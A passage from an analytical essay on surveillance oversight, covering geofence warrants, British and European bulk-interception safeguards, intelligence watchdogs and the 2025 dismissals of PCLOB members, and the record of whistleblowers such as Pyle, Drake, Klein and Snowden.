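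The Supreme Court has been more willing to protect location records. *Chatrie v. United States* began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. The robber stole $195,000, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been near the building around the time of the robbery. One of them belonged to Okello Chatrie.

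On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Court had protected records covering days or months of someone's movements, while this case involved only a few hours, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. Chatrie had agreed to let Google keep his location history, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Justice Samuel Alito dissented.

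The police in Virginia already had a warrant, and the justices left the lower courts to decide whether it was valid, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The answer matters for mass threat detection because the police had good reason to think the robber's phone would be in Google's records, but no particular reason to suspect anyone else nearby. If the courts decide that this is enough for a warrant, a judge could approve a search of everyone in an area to find one person. Otherwise, similar searches of larger populations would be hard to justify in criminal cases.

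The police in *Chatrie* demanded the data from Google, so agencies can still argue that they are free to buy similar records from a broker. And since the case concerned an ordinary robbery, it does not settle what the government may do for foreign intelligence.

### Bulk interception and the British double lock

In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, provided that it has end-to-end safeguards, starting with approval by an independent body. Campaign groups and journalists had brought the case, *Big Brother Watch*, against Britain after Snowden revealed how much internet traffic its agencies were intercepting.

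Britain's old system failed this test in three ways. A government minister authorised the interception without independent approval. Warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. And analysts could use terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior approval inside the agency. Because of these gaps, the court found that Britain had violated the right to privacy. It also found that journalists' sources had too little protection.

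One of the judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought his colleagues had conceded too much by accepting bulk interception in principle. The judgment makes it hard to argue in Europe that such systems are always unlawful. But the safeguards apply to people abroad as well as at home, so the cousin in Izmir could in theory complain about British interception, although he has no Fourth Amendment right against the NSA.

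By the time of the judgment, Britain had replaced the old law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which introduced a "double lock". A minister must decide that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision before the warrant takes effect, except in urgent cases, when approval can follow within days. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and the judge doesn't depend on the government for promotion or votes. A bulk warrant lasts six months and lists the purposes for which analysts may examine the data.

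The Act also contains something close to the rule that American reformers want. Analysts need a further warrant, again from a minister and a judge, for each person known to be in the British Islands whose name or details they use to select and read the content of messages. British agencies have lived with this rule for years, which weakens the claim that no serious intelligence service could. But the rule does not cover data about who contacted whom, and it depends on location, so it would protect the cousin during a holiday in London but not a British citizen living in Spain.

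The commissioners refuse few applications, and the refusals are as hard to interpret as the FISA Court's. The commissioners also depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, admitted serious problems with how it stored and deleted data obtained under warrants. People inside MI5 had known of the risks for years, while judges kept approving warrants based on its assurances. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully, and that the Home Office had missed warning signs and failed to make proper enquiries. Requiring a judge's approval as well as the minister's had not helped, because both relied on the same false account.

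In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as material that is already public. A judge can now approve a whole category of these datasets for a year, and the agency itself decides which datasets belong in it.

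## What have specialist watchdogs achieved, and how easily are they removed?

In 2016 the judges of Canada's Federal Court learned about the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's secret data centre from the annual report of its watchdog, the Security Intelligence Review Committee. For ten years the service had kept metadata that it gathered under the court's own warrants, including metadata about people it did not suspect of anything, without telling the judges who signed the warrants. Justice Simon Noël demanded an explanation. He ruled that autumn that the service had kept the data illegally and had failed in its duty to be frank with the court.

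The court could have stopped the practice at any time but did not know about it. The committee knew but could only recommend changes.

Watchdogs can make such discoveries because they do not need a case, a complaint or a scandal to start looking. Staff who stay for years can learn how a programme works, which few legislators have time to do. Some watchdogs employ engineers, who can examine a system directly instead of relying on a lawyer's description of it. Watchdogs can also check how a system has been used. A judge who must approve a search for the pharmacist's name can consider only what the FBI plans to do, but an inspector at an analyst's terminal a year later could see that a filter had brought up the pharmacist's emails without anyone typing her name.

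Countries have divided this work in different ways.

| Watchdog | Access | Binding powers | Members and staff | Appointment and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: PCLOB | Executive branch records on counterterrorism | None | Up to five members, of whom only the chair is full-time, and a small staff | President, with the Senate's consent, for six years; protection from dismissal is in dispute |
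| Britain: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Agencies and police must give whatever help inspectors need | Judges must approve warrants | About 15 senior judges, with inspectors and a technology panel | Prime minister, on the advice of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor, for three years; removal normally needs a vote of both Houses of Parliament |
| Netherlands: TIB | Mainly what ministers submit | Can block hacking and interception | Three members, mostly with experience as judges | Government, from parliament's nominees, for six years |
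| Netherlands: CTIVD | Direct access to the services' systems | Rulings on complaints; since 2024 it can also halt some operations | A small committee with legal and technical investigators | Government, from parliament's nominees, for six years |
| Germany: Independent Control Council | Files and systems of the foreign intelligence service | Must approve bulk interception and hacking | Six federal judges and an inspection branch | A parliamentary committee elects the judges for twelve years |
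| Canada: NSIRA | National security files across government, except cabinet secrets | None | Up to seven members, with legal and technical staff | Government, after consulting party leaders, for five years; removal only for cause |
| Canada: Intelligence Commissioner | Mainly what ministers submit | Must approve certain ministerial authorisations | One retired judge with a small office | Government, for up to five years; removal only for cause |

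The TIB and Canada's Intelligence Commissioner can refuse permission, but they mostly see what a minister chooses to send them. NSIRA, which replaced the old Canadian committee in 2019, can investigate much more widely but can only make recommendations. It has also had less access in practice than the law gives it, and has complained that the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to the NSA, would not let its staff search the agency's systems directly. Still, when NSIRA reviewed the agency's disclosures of Canadians' identities to other departments, which resemble the unmasking of names in the United States, it found that 28% of the requests lacked enough justification.

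### How MI5 mishandled its data

The judges who approved MI5's warrants relied on its false assurances about how it handled the data. The commissioner's inspectors, who check how agencies use their warrants, did not notice the problem either.

MI5 stored and analysed the data in a computer system but could not be sure who had copied it, or whether anyone deleted it when the law required. Inspectors visited regularly, but they concentrated on whether MI5's warrants were in order and paid less attention to what happened to the data afterwards.

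MI5 told Sir Adrian Fulford, the first commissioner, about the problem in early 2019. He sent in inspectors and concluded that MI5 had held the data unlawfully. He compared its position to "special measures", the British term for close supervision of a failing school. MI5 kept getting warrants while it repaired the system. Fulford's office also began to examine how other agencies and police forces stored their data, which inspectors could have done years earlier.

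The public learned most of the details that June, when the campaign group Liberty obtained documents through a lawsuit. Liberty and another group, Privacy International, then complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for surveillance cases. In 2023 the tribunal ruled against MI5 for the period from late 2014 to April 2019, but it refused to cancel any warrants or order MI5 to delete the data, because of the possible damage to national security.

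The commissioner acted quickly once MI5 admitted the problem, but the case offers much less reassurance that he would have found it himself.

### Germany and the Netherlands

Germany created its present watchdog because its highest court required something like it. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists had challenged the law that let the BND, the foreign intelligence service, intercept foreigners' communications abroad. On 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the German state must respect the privacy of communications wherever it operates, so foreigners abroad also have this constitutional right against the BND.

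The judges also found Germany's existing oversight too weak. They called for a court-like body whose decisions would bind the BND, and for inspectors who could investigate on their own initiative. They also addressed the "third-party rule", a common obstacle to oversight. Under this rule, an agency that receives information from a foreign partner promises not to pass it on without permission, and may treat its own overseers as outsiders. The court told the government to arrange its partnerships so that overseers could see such material.

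For years, staff at the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, used search terms supplied by the NSA, some of which targeted European governments and companies. The German parliament learned of this only in 2015.

The new Independent Control Council began work in January 2022. Outsiders can't easily judge its record, because it reports mostly in secret to a parliamentary committee.

In the Netherlands, the dispute has been about whether binding approval slows intelligence work too much. Since 2018 a minister's permission to hack or intercept has taken effect only if the TIB agrees. The intelligence services complained that this made it hard to follow Russian and Chinese hackers, who switch servers quickly. The government proposed a temporary law to speed things up, and Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned over it in 2022. He thought it would take away too much of the TIB's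 power to assess operations before they began.

The law took effect in July 2024. The services can now add some new targets without returning to the TIB, while the CTIVD follows operations as they run and can order them to stop. Ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. An inspector who follows an operation may well learn more than a panel that reads its plan, but the services may already have hacked a bystander's computer by the time the inspector finds a problem.

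An earlier Dutch case shows how much difference binding powers make. In 2020 the CTIVD found that the services had avoided an eighteen-month limit on keeping bulk data by declaring whole datasets "relevant". Ministers did not fully accept its advice. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom then made a formal complaint to the CTIVD's complaints branch, which can issue binding rulings. In June 2022 the branch ordered the services to delete five datasets holding information about millions of people. The government did not dismiss anyone, but two years later the temporary law passed by parliament changed the rule the CTIVD was enforcing and allowed the services to seek permission to keep such datasets for longer.

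### The American board before 2025

Congress created PCLOB in 2004, inside the White House, with members who served "at the pleasure of the President". One of them, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after officials heavily edited the board's first report to Congress. That year Congress made the board a separate agency and dropped the "at the pleasure" wording, but did not say when a president could dismiss a member.

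The board's best-known success came in January 2014, when it found by three votes to two that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis and should end. The board could not order the NSA to stop, but it had studied the classified details and could explain them publicly, and Congress ended the programme the following year. The board made 22 recommendations across its January report and a July report on Section 702, and it later published assessments of whether the government had followed them.

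The board was much slower with Executive Order 12333. According to PCLOB's *Oversight Reports*, it said in July 2014 that it would review counterterrorism work under the order, but it did not issue its report on XKEYSCORE, a tool NSA analysts use to search internet traffic, until December 2020. No court supervises collection under the order, so the board was one of the few outside bodies that could examine it. Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member, voted against the report because he thought the investigation was too shallow. The board's remit also covers only efforts to protect the country from terrorism, so a programme aimed at spies or drug traffickers may fall outside it.

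Empty seats caused some of the delay. The board needs three members for a quorum, and the dates of service in PCLOB's *Board Members* show that it has often had fewer.

| Period without a quorum | Members in office | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to August 2012 | None | Slow nominations and confirmations |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | Two, then one | Departures and unfilled seats |
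| July 2021 to February 2022 | Two | Departures and unfilled seats |
| Since January 2025 | One | Dismissals |

These gaps add up to nearly half the time since January 2008. The first lasted through most of President Obama's first term. He named two people to the board in January 2011, but the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that even if the Senate had confirmed them at once, the board would still have been one member short. At the start of 2017, members rushed to finish several classified reports, including one on the CIA, before they lost their quorum, according to emails in The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Presidents of both parties have weakened the board simply by being slow to fill it.

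### The dismissals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, the White House emailed the three Democratic members telling them to resign within two days or lose their jobs. The Record reported that it did not ask Beth Williams, the only Republican, to leave. LeBlanc and another Democrat, Edward Felten, refused to resign, and the White House dismissed them. Trump had nominated both men in 2018. Felten is a computer scientist at Princeton, so the board also lost technical knowledge that lawyers could not easily replace.

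That same week Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department. Federal law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. But she did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again a month later. The Justice Department's inspector general kept his post, and his office published its review of the FBI's Section 702 searches that October.

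PCLOB continued with one part-time member, Williams, who said at a conference that having a single member "does not mean our work stops". LeBlanc later told Hendrix, in *Watching the Watchers*, that Williams could not issue reports or guidance on the board's behalf. Staff can still publish their own reports under a policy the full board adopted in October 2024, three months before the dismissals.

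Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) have published several reports, some of them critical. In one, they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and has little effect on where money and agents go, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. In another, they criticised the government's campaign against disinformation on social media for having few safeguards.

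In the board's last full report on Section 702, in 2023, three of its five members wanted a court to approve the FBI's access to the results of searches for Americans. In the April 2026 staff report, the board's staff warned instead that the FBI might be making too few of these searches and could miss threats. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by mostly conservative and libertarian law professors, welcomed the staff report as a strong case for renewing the programme. Nextgov reported that Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". Beth Williams published an article urging Congress to renew Section 702.

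The FBI's searches had fallen sharply since 2023, so a watchdog could reasonably have changed its mind. But members of the boards that produced the two earlier reports on Section 702 could disagree with each other in public, while in 2026 nobody was left on the board to write a dissent.

PCLOB also has a role in trade with Europe. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, and the board reviews some of the American safeguards that support it. Williams discussed that role with the EU's justice commissioner in July 2026. Because of this role, European governments and courts have some reason to care whether the board is independent. That gives the White House a commercial reason to keep the board in existence, but a weaker reason to appoint members who would criticise the White House.

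### The lawsuit and *Trump v. Slaughter*

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, arguing that the dismissals were meant only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. The case went to Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's misuse of phone records in 2009 as a FISA Court judge.

In his *Memorandum Opinion* of 21 May 2025, Walton called the board an "independent, nonpartisan board of experts". He held that Congress had designed it to be independent, so a president needed a good reason to dismiss a member, and he ordered the government to let both men return. On 1 July an appeals court suspended his order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the judges thought the government would probably win, because the president can dismiss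 officers at this level at will unless a law clearly says otherwise. They then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided a larger one.

The larger case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator. The law let a president dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and Congress relied on the ruling when it created dozens of other agencies.

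On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it on his behalf. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution never mentions removing officials and that the founders' generation disagreed about it. The same day, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's distinct history.

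*Slaughter* does not clearly settle what happens to PCLOB. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, while PCLOB only reads files, writes reports and gives advice. Its former members can therefore argue that they never exercised the power that the president must control. But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and it overruled anything else that remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

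The former members could also lose before a court reaches that question. The FTC's law explicitly limited dismissals, but the law on PCLOB doesn't mention them. If the appeals judges still think Congress has to be explicit, Trump was free to dismiss the members even if the Constitution allows Congress to limit dismissals.

Members of Congress (2025), whose lawyers included one from Ron Wyden's office, filed a brief for LeBlanc and Felten, while twenty states and the Arizona Legislature supported the government. On 13 November 2026, James (2026) made the Brennan Center's case for the two men in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Four days later, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that an appeals panel had considered removals at "two obscure government boards". The court had announced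 no decision by early December.

Even a court victory would not restore the board's quorum of three. According to Walton's order, Felten could have served until 29 January 2026 at the latest, while LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If LeBlanc returned, he and Williams would be the only two members. Trump would still have to nominate a third, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee.

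### Who should be able to dismiss a watchdog?

Roberts defended the president's removal power on democratic grounds. Voters can punish a president for what his government does, but they cannot vote out an official he is unable to dismiss. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove subordinates for them to answer to him, and for him to answer to the voters.

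A critic of PCLOB could add that its members are partisan. In 2023 they split along party lines over whether searches should require court approval, so a new president might reasonably see the Democratic majority as political opponents with access to his secrets.

The opposing argument is that officials cannot check a person who is free to dismiss them. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Slaughter thought it vital for the FTC to stay independent. Independence matters even more for a body that inspects secret surveillance. Voters can judge a president on how he enforces consumer law because they can see it, but they cannot punish him for surveillance they know nothing about, and a watchdog is one of the few ways they might find out. A president's power to dismiss its members may therefore make him less accountable,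 even by Roberts's standard.

That reply is strongest for a watchdog that only investigates and reports. A body that can forbid an operation takes a decision away from someone voters elected, and if an attack followed, voters could not remove the people who had refused permission. Britain's double lock and its Canadian equivalent reduce this problem by requiring approval from both an elected minister and a judge.

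The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit a president's influence over commissions by requiring a quorum or a large majority before they act. This could work well for a regulator, because a president who leaves seats empty also loses the use of the regulator's powers. But a president who wants less scrutiny from a watchdog gains from every empty seat, and PCLOB's quorum rule meant that three dismissals were enough to disable it. Congress could do more good by letting the remaining members start investigations, or by letting departing members stay until the Senate confirms their successors.

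Congress could also put the watchdog in the legislative branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and it already has one, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and programmes. Only Congress, not the president, can remove the office's head, who serves for up to fifteen years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recently examined FBI "assessments", which agents can open without any factual evidence of wrongdoing. Agents had used them on journalists, religious institutions and elected officials, according to Nextgov's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority* (2026). GAO (2026) found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the assessment rules. The FBI acknowledged that this probably misses some violations, but had not checked whether other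 tools could find them. The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office only about once every four years.

The auditors marked that report for official use only, and the public can read it because the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, published a copy. Intelligence agencies have resisted the office's requests for years, and it has many other programmes to audit. It could take over some of PCLOB's work, but Congress would probably have to give it clearer rights of access and more staff with security clearances.

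### What watchdogs have published about AI

PCLOB lists no general study of AI in intelligence work among its reports. Its staff have reviewed facial recognition at airport checkpoints, and their report *Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025) examines the tools the FBI uses to search social media, commercial databases and other material it can find online or buy.

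The FBI let PCLOB publish parts of the bureau's internal rules for the first time. But it would not let PCLOB tell the public about its use of Clearview AI, which identifies people by comparing their faces with images from the internet, or of two other search tools, Babel Street and ZeroFox. Congress and the White House received a fuller version. PCLOB's staff also reported, based on the FBI's written answers to their questions, that the FBI does not buy continuous or real-time location data.

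Staff considered open source information "among the least intrusive means of investigation" because anyone can obtain it. That describes Clearview AI poorly, since the staff themselves note that the public has no access to the tool. A stranger can look at a woman's photograph on a café's website, but cannot use it to find every other picture of her online. The Dutch CTIVD was more worried by similar technology, and warned in 2022 that tools for automatically searching online sources, including leaked and commercial data, had outgrown the safeguards in Dutch law.

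The board approved the FBI project in January 2017, before ChatGPT existed, and the staff report came out almost nine years later, in November 2025. Staff could not judge how well the FBI's rules worked because several were too new, and they did not examine how other intelligence agencies use the same kinds of data. NSIRA has since begun a broader review of how Canada's security agencies use and govern AI.

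## How much has depended on insiders who disclosed?

Legislators, judges and watchdogs can correct only what they know about. Several of the largest American monitoring programmes became public because people who had seen the evidence took it to reporters. Some had tried official channels first, while others did not think any were worth trying.

### Christopher Pyle and the Army's files

In the late 1960s Captain Christopher Pyle taught law to counterintelligence agents at an Army school in Baltimore. After one class, an officer told Pyle he knew little about the Army's work on protests and offered him a tour. Pyle saw thirteen teletype machines printing agents' reports from around the country, and punch cards about people, most of whom had only attended a lecture or a church meeting, according to an interview in Common Dreams (2020).

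Pyle left the Army in 1968 without raising the matter internally. He wrote an article that contained no classified material, and after *The New York Times* declined it, *Washington Monthly* published it in January 1970. He then looked for a member of Congress who would investigate.

*Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (Baskir, 1974) describes how this nearly came to nothing. Baskir was chief counsel to the Senate subcommittee that took up the case. When legislators asked about the article, the Army's general counsel sent them a long and plausible letter, and most of them lost interest. The subcommittee's chairman, Sam Ervin of North Carolina, persisted, partly because Pyle had already taught his staff enough to see what the letter left out. The general counsel did not know the full story either. He had told Congress that certain computers did not exist, then came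 across them during an inspection.

By the autumn of 1970 the staff still had little idea how large the programme was. That December John O'Brien, a former Army intelligence sergeant, saw a television documentary about it and wrote to the politicians who appeared in it. He described how the Army had monitored some 800 people in Illinois alone, including Senator Adlai Stevenson. The Secretary of the Army denied that the Army had monitored Stevenson, but two months later it admitted that it had found a file on him. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, the Army kept files on some 100,000 Americans in total.

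The Army ended the programme and destroyed many of the files, though the courts did not force it to. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled five to four against people who had sued over the monitoring. Pentagon investigators looked for errors in Pyle's work and accused him of fathering illegitimate children, and he faced threats of prosecution. President Nixon put Pyle on his enemies list, which led to a tax audit and a $154 refund.

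### The burglary in Media, Pennsylvania

The people who exposed the FBI were outsiders. Eight anti-war activists believed that the bureau was spying on protesters, and one of them, John Raines, thought nobody in Washington would hold J. Edgar Hoover to account. They tried no official channel. On the night of 8 March 1971, they broke into a small FBI office and took its files, and they later mailed copies to reporters, according to WGBH's *The Secret Burglary That Exposed J. Edgar Hoover’s FBI* (2014).

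One document told agents to make people feel there was an FBI agent behind every mailbox. Another had a routing slip marked "COINTELPRO", a word reporters didn't understand at the time. Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst, recounts that Carl Stern of NBC noticed the word in March 1972 and asked for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Stern had to sue for them, and the public first learned what COINTELPRO was in December 1973.

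According to Today in Civil Liberties History, the burglary also led Hoover to end the programme, though some of its practices may have continued. Hundreds of agents searched for the burglars but failed to identify them. Most of the group came forward in 2014, long after the deadline for charging them had passed.

Many agents had taken part in COINTELPRO over its fifteen years, and none of them had exposed it.

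### Thomas Drake and William Binney

William Binney, a senior technical official at the NSA, helped design ThinThread, a system that would sort internet traffic automatically and mask Americans' data. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, chose a larger and much more expensive system called Trailblazer. In September 2002 Binney, two other former NSA officials and a congressional staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the NSA, joined them on condition that his name stayed secret. He had already gone to his superiors and to Congress, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016).

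The inspector general raised major concerns about Trailblazer in a 2004 report, so the complaint channel worked in a narrow sense. But the report was secret, and Drake went to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. His disclosures drew attention to waste but did not end any surveillance. The complaint had been largely about money. Hayden maintained that ThinThread could not have handled the volume of modern communications.

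The warrantless programme of 2001 became public another way, after Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called *The New York Times* from a payphone in 2004. In 2007, FBI agents looking for the newspaper's sources raided the homes of Binney, Drake and the other complainants. They also searched Tamm's home, but prosecutors charged only Drake.

In April 2010 Drake faced ten felony counts. The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses* reports that he had gathered several of the documents in the case to support the inspector general complaint. The government dropped all ten counts on the eve of trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. At sentencing, the prosecutor asked for a $50,000 fine to "send a message" to other employees. The judge refused and called the long wait for charges "unconscionable", according to Secrecy News' *Handling of Drake Leak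 Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (2011). Drake lost his government career and took a job in an Apple store.

John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that his colleagues had given Drake's name to the Justice Department and withheld evidence that could have helped him. If Crane is right, Drake came to prosecutors' attention because he had used the official channel.

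### Mark Klein and the room at AT&T

Mark Klein was a technician at an AT&T building in San Francisco. In 2003 he learned that a device there was copying the light in fibre-optic cables and sending the copy to a locked room that normally only a technician with NSA clearance could enter. He kept wiring diagrams when he retired in 2004.

As a telephone company technician, Klein had no inspector general to go to, and he did nothing with the papers until *The New York Times* reported the warrantless programme. In January 2006 he took them to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which was preparing to sue AT&T. The papers gave outsiders their first physical evidence that the NSA was tapping domestic internet cables, though Klein could not see what happened to the messages inside the room.

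Klein's evidence changed less than he had hoped. Congress protected the companies from lawsuits in 2008, and a judge dismissed the case the following year. The government never prosecuted him, and he died in 2025.

### Edward Snowden

Snowden was a systems administrator and later an analyst for NSA contractors, with access to files far beyond his own work. In June 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. He says he had raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA said it had found no formal complaint, and released one email he had sent to its lawyers asking whether an executive order could override a statute.

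President Obama and Hillary Clinton maintained that Snowden should have used official channels. He answered that taking evidence of serious wrongdoing to an inspector general is "often a mistake", according to Common Dreams (2016), and Drake's treatment gave him some reason to think so. A more basic limitation of official channels was that a successful complaint about the phone-records programme would have reached people who already knew about it. The FISA Court had approved the programme, and the intelligence committees were aware of it.

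Besides the 2015 reform, Snowden's disclosures led to the release of court opinions, late notices of surveillance to defendants such as Hasbajrami, and the European case against British interception. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the phone-records programme had broken the law, but Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, which does not let a defendant argue that the disclosure served the public. He was in Moscow when his passport became unusable, and he has been a Russian citizen since 2022.

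### The government's case against disclosure

A newspaper article about how an agency intercepts messages reaches the agency's targets as well as voters, and a terrorist who reads it can change how he communicates. In a bipartisan 2016 report, the House Intelligence Committee said that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, and that most of them concerned military and intelligence work and had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Snowden also told a Hong Kong newspaper about American hacking of Chinese computers, which is ordinary espionage.

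Much of the evidence of damage is classified, so outsiders cannot check it. Officials have exaggerated such dangers before. Baskir writes that the Defense Department refused for more than a year to declassify the Senate staff's report on the Army files. When Ervin threatened to have the Senate declassify the material, a military lawyer read the staff report and the committee's draft in 75 minutes and found no danger to national security.

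The government also objects that a leaker overrides elected officials. Voters choose a president and legislators to decide what stays secret, and Snowden was not elected. An employee with different politics could use Snowden's reasoning to justify exposing a lawful operation against a foreign army, and a later election could not undo the disclosure.

This objection is strongest when elected officials understood what they were approving. Many members of Congress who voted to renew Section 215 in 2011 did not know how the government interpreted it. In the Army's case, civilian leaders did not know what their officers were doing, so Pyle's disclosure helped restore civilian control. The objection applies more strongly to the breadth of what Snowden took than to his decision to expose the phone-records programme. Eric Holder, who was Attorney General when prosecutors charged Snowden, said in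 2016 that Snowden had performed a public service by starting the debate but had broken the law and should be punished.

### The legal channels

Intelligence staff can report a problem to a supervisor, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor with an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of law in a classified programme, can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the complainant can still go to the committees, but must first get instructions on how to do so securely.

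The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid retaliation. President Obama banned it for employees in 2012, and Congress wrote protections into law in 2014. Contractors gained comparable protection only in 2018, five years after Snowden's disclosures. People who allege retaliation still cannot normally go to court. They appeal to inspectors general, and agency heads make the final decision.

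A disagreement about policy does not count as an urgent concern, so staff who object to a programme that government lawyers and a secret court consider legal have little scope to report it. They may also not know their rights. *Watchdog* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements do not comply with whistleblower law and that the agency fails to educate workers about the protections they have. Staff may also doubt that an inspector general can protect them. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026.

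In May 2025, a complainant alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had withheld classified information for political reasons. The inspector general's office judged that allegation not credible, Newsday reported, so the deadline for forwarding a credible complaint may not have applied. But the complainant could still go to Congress, and asked for instructions on 6 June, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026).

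Congressional leaders received a heavily redacted copy on 2 February 2026. The new inspector general, Christopher Fox, blamed the delay on the complexity of the material, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her she still needed to provide security guidance. Three weeks later she had still not told the complainant how to contact the committees, according to a letter from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). Her office also refused to show the leaders the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege.

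Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the complaint had merit. Either way, the complainant needed instructions from the person the complaint was about.

An earlier complaint did reach Congress. In 2019 an intelligence officer reported Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, and the inspector general found the complaint credible. The acting intelligence director at first withheld it, but the inspector general told Congress it existed, and the House impeached Trump that December. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. In 2026 ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* attacked the inquiry for relying on second-hand evidence.

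### What official oversight found first

Official oversight has a better record than the famous leaks suggest. In 2007, for example, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", many of them containing false promises that subpoenas would follow. Congress had ordered the review without being prompted by a leak.

| Abuse | Who uncovered it | Did they already know about the programme? |
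|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Church Committee staff, from references in government files | No |
| The FBI's exigent letters | Justice Department's inspector general | Yes |
| The NSA's improper alert list | Justice Department lawyers | Yes |
| Errors in the Carter Page applications | Justice Department's inspector general | Yes |
| The FBI's unlogged filter searches | Justice Department lawyers | Yes |

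SHAMROCK is the most impressive of these discoveries, although the Church Committee was set up because of a newspaper story that relied on inside sources. In the other cases, officials found that an agency had broken the rules of a programme they already supervised. Auditors are well placed to find such violations because they have the rules and some of the records.

Disclosures to the press have mattered more when the programme itself was the problem. In some cases overseers did not know about the programme, as with the Army's files, and in others they had accepted it, as with the bulk collection of phone records. But nobody can work out from these cases what share of abuses official oversight finds, because they leave out the abuses that neither auditors nor insiders exposed.

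### The arithmetic of secrecy

A programme that needs many people is harder to keep secret. Suppose each of *n* insiders independently has the same chance *p* of disclosing it in a given year. Each person's chance of staying silent is 1 − *p*, so the chance that everyone does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of disclosing a programme in a given year, a programme with 1,000 insiders has about a 63% chance of being disclosed that year. With 20 insiders, the chance is about 2%. The larger programme would have an even chance of staying secret for about eight months, and the smaller one for nearly 35 years.

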